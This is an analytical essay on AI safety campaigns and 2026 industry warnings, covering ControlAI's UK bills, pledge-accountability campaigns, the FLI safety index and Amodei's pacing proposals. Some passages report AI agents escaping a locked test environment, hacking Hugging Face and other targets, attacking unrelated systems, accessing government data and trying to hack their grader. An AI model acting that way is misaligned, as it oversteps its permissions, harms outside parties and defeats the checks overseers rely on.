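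ControlAI had similar success in Canada with even fewer people. One employee met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months, according to lgonza, and Andrea reports that this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, who had the idea for the 2023 statement. Most of the witnesses Miotti names had been making the same case for years. The hearings are good evidence that a small campaign can bring a new subject before a legislature, but weaker evidence that the legislators weighed the campaign's case against opposing views.

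### Emergency powers and a proposed ban

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and other supporters of ControlAI tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs sponsored it. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It also defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

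A large advantage of amending a government bill is that the government will find time for the bill itself. But MPs had still not considered this amendment in early May, and papers listed by UK Parliament show that the bill had reached the Lords by June. The bill was not yet law at the end of November.

Sobel made a second, far more ambitious attempt on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. The first purpose listed in ControlAI's text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would also restrict technologies that lead towards superintelligence, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

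The bill defines a superintelligent system by the damage it could do to national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. This definition partly answers Dean Ball's complaint that a ban would cover brilliant but harmless systems, because an AI that only proves theorems would be legal. It leaves open how anyone would find out what a system can do before a company has built it. The restrictions on earlier steps are meant to address this, but a court would have to decide how far back they reach.

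Sobel's speech relied more on security and sovereignty than on extinction. He described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. In terms of securitisation theory, he presented AI as a threat to the nation's survival, but the exceptional measures he wanted were a ban and a treaty rather than a faster British programme.

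Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Bills from individual MPs very rarely pass without government support, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. Sobel argued that his would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

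Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to pursue a treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the statement, which asked only for regulation. Since 93 members of the two Houses had signed the statement by May, a fair number seem to have been content with regulation or unwilling to oppose the government openly.

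The bill's next debate, its second reading, was due on 13 November. On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and ControlAI supporter, led a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs had not debated Sobel's bill on the 13th. Lake called for binding rules and an international agreement, but debates of this kind do not oblige ministers to act.

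### What the government did

For most of the campaign, the government's answer hardly changed. In a written reply of 12 November 2025, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that existing rules already applied to AI. Three weeks later the minister Kanishka Narayan also told MPs that the possibility must be taken seriously. In January, when peers asked about superintelligence, a minister declined to "speculate on legislation", as Westminster Brief records. Asked about an AI law in July, the government pointed to a bill meant to make regulation help economic growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Meanwhile, ControlAI's list had passed 100 names and then 125.

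One likely reason is that the campaign mostly reached people who do not make government policy. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI, according to official disclosures that lgonza collected. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and many of these meetings may have had nothing to do with safety. But a minister who heard from the industry several times a week would need a strong reason to side with a few dozen backbenchers.

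The government became a little more open in the autumn. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it rejected Sobel's bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He proposed a new Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and an international "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents and let independent experts check how they manage risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, as the 70 lawmakers had asked. He did not propose a ban, and a week later his business secretary ruled out an AI law.

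Burnham had more immediate reasons than a letter from September. He cited a briefing from the AI Security Institute and had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. Someone had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems, apparently with the help of AI, and AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States earlier in the year. He was also a new prime minister who needed an agenda for the G20 presidency. The campaign may have made it easier for him to talk about losing control of AI, since a prime minister sounds less eccentric doing so when former ministers from several parties already do.

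The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view with little visible help from the campaign. Only one of its eleven members, Chris Bloore, appears on ControlAI's list. When the committee explained in November why trust in AI had fallen, it cited agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems.

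## Campaigns to hold companies to their safety pledges

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers, including some who signed ControlAI's statement, signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to be open about its safety tests. Campaigns of this kind need no new law. Campaigners take a developer's public promise, show that the developer has broken it, and try to ensure that the breach has consequences for the developer.

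It is easier to show that a company has broken a safety pledge, for example by publishing a safety report three weeks late, than to prove that a new model endangers humanity. Companies caught breaking a pledge can lose staff, customers and political goodwill. These campaigns are limited because companies write their own pledges and can word them vaguely. Punishing broken pledges may also lead companies to make fewer of them.

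### The promises made at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable and describe what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks.

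Campaigners could easily check whether a framework existed by February, but they could hardly check the promise to stop, because each company set its own thresholds and could let its approach "evolve" if it published its reasons. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

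Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise, which carried no penalty for failure. It gave six of them an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Some caught up later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from ten of the original signatories. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had published documents that did not cover severe risks from frontier models.

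Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge led to at most seven new ones. The deadline probably helped, since several of the new frameworks appeared in the days before the Paris summit. Google DeepMind also revised its framework on 4 February, according to its version history.

The frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Low scores are not surprising, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that most could have promised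 much more. Many companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development, so no one can show that a company broke its pledge by not taking them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Departing staff can reveal things that outsiders cannot check. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth.

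Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it.

OpenAI had made no written pledge against such agreements, but they were hard to reconcile with its claim to be building AI for everyone's benefit. The company was also losing senior safety researchers that month, which gave it good reason to reassure those who remained. Its concession was quick and real, and required it to give up almost nothing.

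In 2023 OpenAI pledged that research on controlling superintelligence would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this research never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after its two leaders left, and moved the remaining researchers to other groups.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter lists human extinction among the possible dangers, but its requests concern employees' freedom to speak about risks. It asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect employees who went public after other routes had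 failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, whereas much of what worried them was legal.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In its framework, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Stelling and colleagues found no such promise in any other company's framework. California's SB 53 then gave some employees legal protection. The letter's influence on each of these changes is hard to separate from that of the earlier scandal. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite having a reasonable whistleblowing policy.

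### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Anyone could use the model for free, but Google's head of product for Gemini said it needed no report yet because the release was "experimental". Fortune (2025) pointed out on 9 April that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models. Google did not answer the magazine's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

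A week later Google published a six-page model card, a document that describes how a company built and tested a model. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the card did not mention outside testing until Google revised it on 28 April, and the revision did not name the testers. Google had therefore corrected the most obvious fault before the campaign against it began in earnest, so press questions are a likelier cause of the correction than the campaign.

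PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 to campaign for a halt to developing more powerful AI, took up the case that summer. Briefly's *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety* describes the mock trial its supporters staged outside Google DeepMind's London office. Its volunteers also emailed their MPs. These efforts led to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, 14 of them MPs and the rest peers, bishops and members of the devolved legislatures.

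The letter cites estimates by Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio that AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. It demands only that Google DeepMind count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each model who tested it and when. Lawmakers who doubt those estimates could still want this information about testing.

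PauseAI's accusation was partly right. The Seoul text requires companies to explain the role of outsiders, which Google had declined to do when asked. But it does not require them to do so for every model or by a certain date, and they have to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The White House pledge was clearer about reports on new models. Google's label would also have made any such pledge easy to avoid, since a company could call each release experimental until people lost interest. OpenAI similarly declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

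Google DeepMind told Nolan that it was keeping its commitments and that the AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its public release, too late to warn anyone about a danger before the public had it. The letter helped bring out this detail, which Google would not tell Fortune in April.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz noted that it published safety results with the model in November 2025, but he was disappointed that it still did not name the outside testers. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named three of them: Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. This went some way towards what the lawmakers wanted, although publishing on time for one model did not commit Google to a timetable for all of them. Google also had a legal reason to prepare such documents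 on time, because European Union rules on general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025.

### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI's protests have been small. About five people came to its first, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels in May 2023, and by its own count its largest, in London, drew 300. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate group PauseAI US, has said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

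In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence, targeting developers rather than governments. Michael Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week because he thought a one-day protest was too easy for a company to ignore. The strikes attracted press attention, but no developer stopped work. Protesters had also gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, partly over its decision to relax a ban on military uses, but OpenAI did not restore the ban.

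A company can wait out a protest by a few dozen people more easily than it can explain to a reporter why a document is missing. Even if the protest over Gemini changed no minds inside the company, it may have been useful in recruiting signatories for the letter.

### Grading the companies

Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute has regularly published an index that grades AI companies on safety. At the launch, its president, Max Tegmark, told IEEE Spectrum that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". The institute now says it wants to create "reputational pressure". For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies.

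| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 (score) | Information sharing, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D | F |
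| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | D- | F |

Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping very powerful systems under control. A company can raise its grade for sharing information by publishing what it already knows, but it can't raise its existential safety grade this way because nobody yet has a proven method of control to publish.

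Tegmark told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index was affecting discussions inside companies. He said five of the nine companies had answered the survey, after little initial interest. Those five also rank highest. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers information they can credit, so the ranking may partly measure cooperation with the institute.

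Overall grades give little evidence that the index makes companies safer. Between December and July, only Meta's rose and four fell. The reviewers are also not neutral about the danger. They include Stuart Russell, who signed both of the institute's letters on stopping development, and David Krueger, who had the idea for the 2023 extinction statement. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers add safety controls themselves. That might explain a low grade for safeguards, but not Mistral's failure to publish the framework it promised at Seoul.

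### The retreat from promises to pause

A promise to stop is easy to keep until a company's models get close to the threshold. By 2025, OpenAI was reporting that its models could soon help novices create known biological threats. That April, it revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors did. Anthropic once described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The institute's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of that policy.

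The usual defence is that if one careful company pauses, a careless one takes the lead. The argument is serious, but it was just as true when the companies made their promises. It also fits with their executives' calls in 2026 for a slowdown that would bind everyone, since a company that would fall behind if it paused alone has good reason to want its rivals to pause too.

Reputational pressure had little effect here because the leading companies moved in the same direction. A researcher or customer who disliked Anthropic's retreat had no obviously stricter competitor to turn to, and Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place. Similarly, several of these companies now seek military work, which they had previously banned. Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies that measure risk against their competitors could lower standards together. They also found that companies had weakened some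 commitments without a clear explanation, although the Seoul text includes a request for reasons.

Some pledges have affected products. Anthropic's own policy required the safeguards it added to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, which took engineering work and restricted what the model would do. But Anthropic had adopted the policy before the Seoul summit, and no outside campaign had caught it breaking the policy. OpenAI's broader testing, which the index praises, must also cost money, but no published figures show whether spending on safety has kept up with spending on more powerful models.

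Governments have begun to make parts of these voluntary promises mandatory. The fines in SB 53 make it more expensive for a large developer to break its own framework, but also give the developer a reason to promise less. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

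## Warnings from inside the AI companies, 2026

PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute pressed AI companies from outside by grading them and pointing out promises they had broken. In 2026 the most prominent warnings came from employees and chief executives of the leading developers, who argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up and asked the US government to help slow it down. Their request was similar to the one the pause letter had made to these companies three years earlier.

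| Date in 2026 | Who | To whom | Request | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 employees of AI companies | US government | Support international work on tools for pacing AI | AI that automates its own development |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | Researchers at AI companies | Rethink their work | Superhuman systems that improve themselves |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Other developers, then governments | Evaluators inside each company, shared limits on speed, talks with authoritarian states | Self-improving AI and uncontrolled swarms of agents |
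| 30 November | Amodei | Congress | A law with five elements | Self-improvement without human checks |

### The Hugging Face incident

Anthropic began to raise the alarm on 7 April, when it revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Claude was by then writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

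Pigman (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* that Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but expected rivals to race ahead if only one company stopped. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If the faster company takes most of the customers, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. The usual solution is an authority that can make both slow down. Amodei had little faith that political institutions would act quickly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

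On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) later added that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. It also described the agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

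Sam Altman described one security incident as the first he had "felt very viscerally", and was a little surprised that more people did not react as he did. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reports that OpenAI paused its own testing while it strengthened the barriers around its test environments. Altman also said the industry might eventually have to agree to slow down.

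The Hugging Face hack comes close to the strict definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, it had a named victim, and officials and the public could learn of it from the same announcement. But Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. People could see the oil that the Exxon Valdez spill left on beaches, but they had to rely on experts to tell them how bad the hack might have been.

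### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, two of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Staff at newer firms such as Thinking Machines signed too, according to *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, and Willison (2026) noticed Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among them.

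Unlike the pause letter, this one was signed by some of the people best placed to slow AI down, but it asked much less of them. The signatories wanted Washington to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One such tool might let inspectors confirm that a data centre was not training a model above an agreed size. The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible in case, as Nolan put it, one "ever becomes necessary", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's endorsement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was more cautious still, as the company believed that the world would need to pace AI if development accelerated enough "at some point in the future".

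Like the 2015 letter, it required no sacrifice from its signatories when they signed, but it left their employers less able to dismiss a slowdown as a fantasy held by outsiders.

The Hugging Face incident probably brought the letter attention and signatures rather than inspiring it. Anthropic had already asked in June for a way to pause, and a week would be a short time to collect more than a thousand signatures.

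Days earlier, some of the same companies had signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two letters are hard to reconcile, because a government can tell a company to delay its next model but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic did not sign the open-weight letter. In its response, which Willison describes, Amodei denied ever wanting a ban on such models but asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model.

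### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and thought both companies were acting irresponsibly. He accused them of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. His main worry was recursive self-improvement. He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that could acquire power and resources of their own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026).

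The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, adds that Anthropic's head of alignment shared his concern and admitted that the company had no clear solution.

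Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not answered the essential question of what people were supposed to do about it. The complaint is fair with regard to the public, since the post frightened readers without offering them a remedy. But Coxon did call on other staff to reconsider their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. A few thousand people could act on that request the same day, by refusing a project or leaving.

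### Amodei's three steps

Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for an AI slowdown. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which put the essay at 3,800 words and noted how soon it followed Coxon's resignation. Amodei gave two other reasons for writing it: AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. The essay took its title from the July letter, which he had signed, so the resignation may have affected its timing more than its argument.

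Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
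3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step, having evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for anyone else. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators on site do not depend on a company to tell them when a model is ready or who has tested it, which addresses a weakness that PauseAI's campaign over Gemini had exposed.

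Amodei used "pacing" in the essay to mean taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not halting development. He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because the models of that year could barely act as agents or deceive anybody. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The essay explains what the extra time would be for better than the pause letter did. Its argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which developed several generations of models between the letter and the essay.

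He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman agreed with his essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported its direction.

### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

President Trump first responded on 14 September by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The next day, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the panic a political ploy by the largest companies and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).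 Anyone who did so would presumably have had to compensate Coxon for the shares Coxon gave away.

Two weeks later Trump invited the executives to the White House. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use in place of "AI". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump considered it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes, though it leaves room for later laws. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was "a start", but Sacks treated the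 matter as settled.

The accord includes part of Amodei's first step, but it sets no limit on speed. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Other events besides the essay helped bring the executives to Washington. Basu presents the accord as a response to an alarming run of safety failures. The same month, Nextgov had reported that OpenAI's agents had gained access to data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. This gave the administration good reason to be seen acting, even without Amodei's essay.

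During a state visit in September, the White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline resembles the third step in Amodei's essay, but governments prepare state visits for months, so the essay is unlikely to have prompted it.

Trump's tone changed unevenly over the autumn. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". These positions are compatible if the guardrails are promises like those in the accord.

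Meanwhile, the executives giving the warnings had become unpopular in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials saw the current AI leaders as a "monumental political liability".

### The antitrust suit

An agreement among competitors to slow down could violate antitrust law, which forbids rivals to agree to produce less because customers then pay more or get worse products. An agreement to release better models later looks much the same to customers. Amodei had conceded in his essay that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging".

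On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is the public statements. Executives who say similar things in the same week have not necessarily agreed on anything, and one company's promise to admit evaluators does not restrict another's products. The suit could still discourage companies from holding the private meetings they would need to settle the details of a slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

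This gives the companies a reason unrelated to hype to want a law. If Congress sets the pace, they can obey a statute instead of reaching an agreement with their rivals that a court might call a cartel.

### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that careful companies can build it safely.

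VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the details that would affect companies most. The government could block a training run or a release, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If building each model takes six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months. If AI later cut the work to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four months. The rule would slow a company proportionally much more when AI was improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people are most likely to lose control.

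Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a memo the same day proposing a different kind of limit. They wanted developers to share a ceiling on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which only requires tracking time, OpenAI's ceiling requires an agreed measure of intelligence, so it has the same problem with definitions that Dean Ball found in the proposal to ban superintelligence. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

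Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. That was true in Washington, but the other developers were asking for limits of their own. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after the first essay. The White House task force's December deadline for hiring outside auditors at least sets a date for part of what the accord promised.

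The companies' own conduct changed a little more. Anthropic began to work with embedded evaluators. Amodei also disclosed that the company had pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and delayed pretraining its next one by six weeks. The delay is a small version of the six-month pause that the pause letter demanded of all the companies. It also casts some doubt on the argument that a company cannot slow down alone. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believed by then that their strongest internal models were not safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Their discontent explains the delay at least as well as any campaign does.

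### Whether the warnings are marketing

In October, Scott Alexander listed three cynical explanations of these warnings, all of which he considers clearly false (*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). The first is that the companies are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must also be able to do office work. The second is that they are distracting people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third is that they want rules that only a few large, well-connected companies can meet.

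The companies' finances give an obvious basis for the suspicion. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. In a leaked prospectus, the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

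The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of what its executives believe. Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, because investors may sue over a risk that the company knew about and left out. Cautious lawyers would include the warning even if the executives didn't believe it.

Alexander first replies that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He also cites people who left AI companies and gave up or risked a fortune to speak, such as Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried. If warnings of doom sold AI, LeCun would have a financial reason to issue them. This reply is a strong argument against the idea that companies invented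 the danger. It does not explain why a particular executive repeats the warning at a particular time, because a company can exploit a worry it did not create.

His second reply is that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race and hoped developers could cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body like NATO, which is recognisably the same idea as the 2026 plan.

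The history fits Amodei much better than it fits everyone who now agrees with him. According to Hedley's account in the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, Brockman kept responding to the 2017 plan with "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Nine years later, Brockman signed the memo that asked for shared limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind after seeing what OpenAI's agents did, but his early beliefs can't be used as evidence that he is sincere now.

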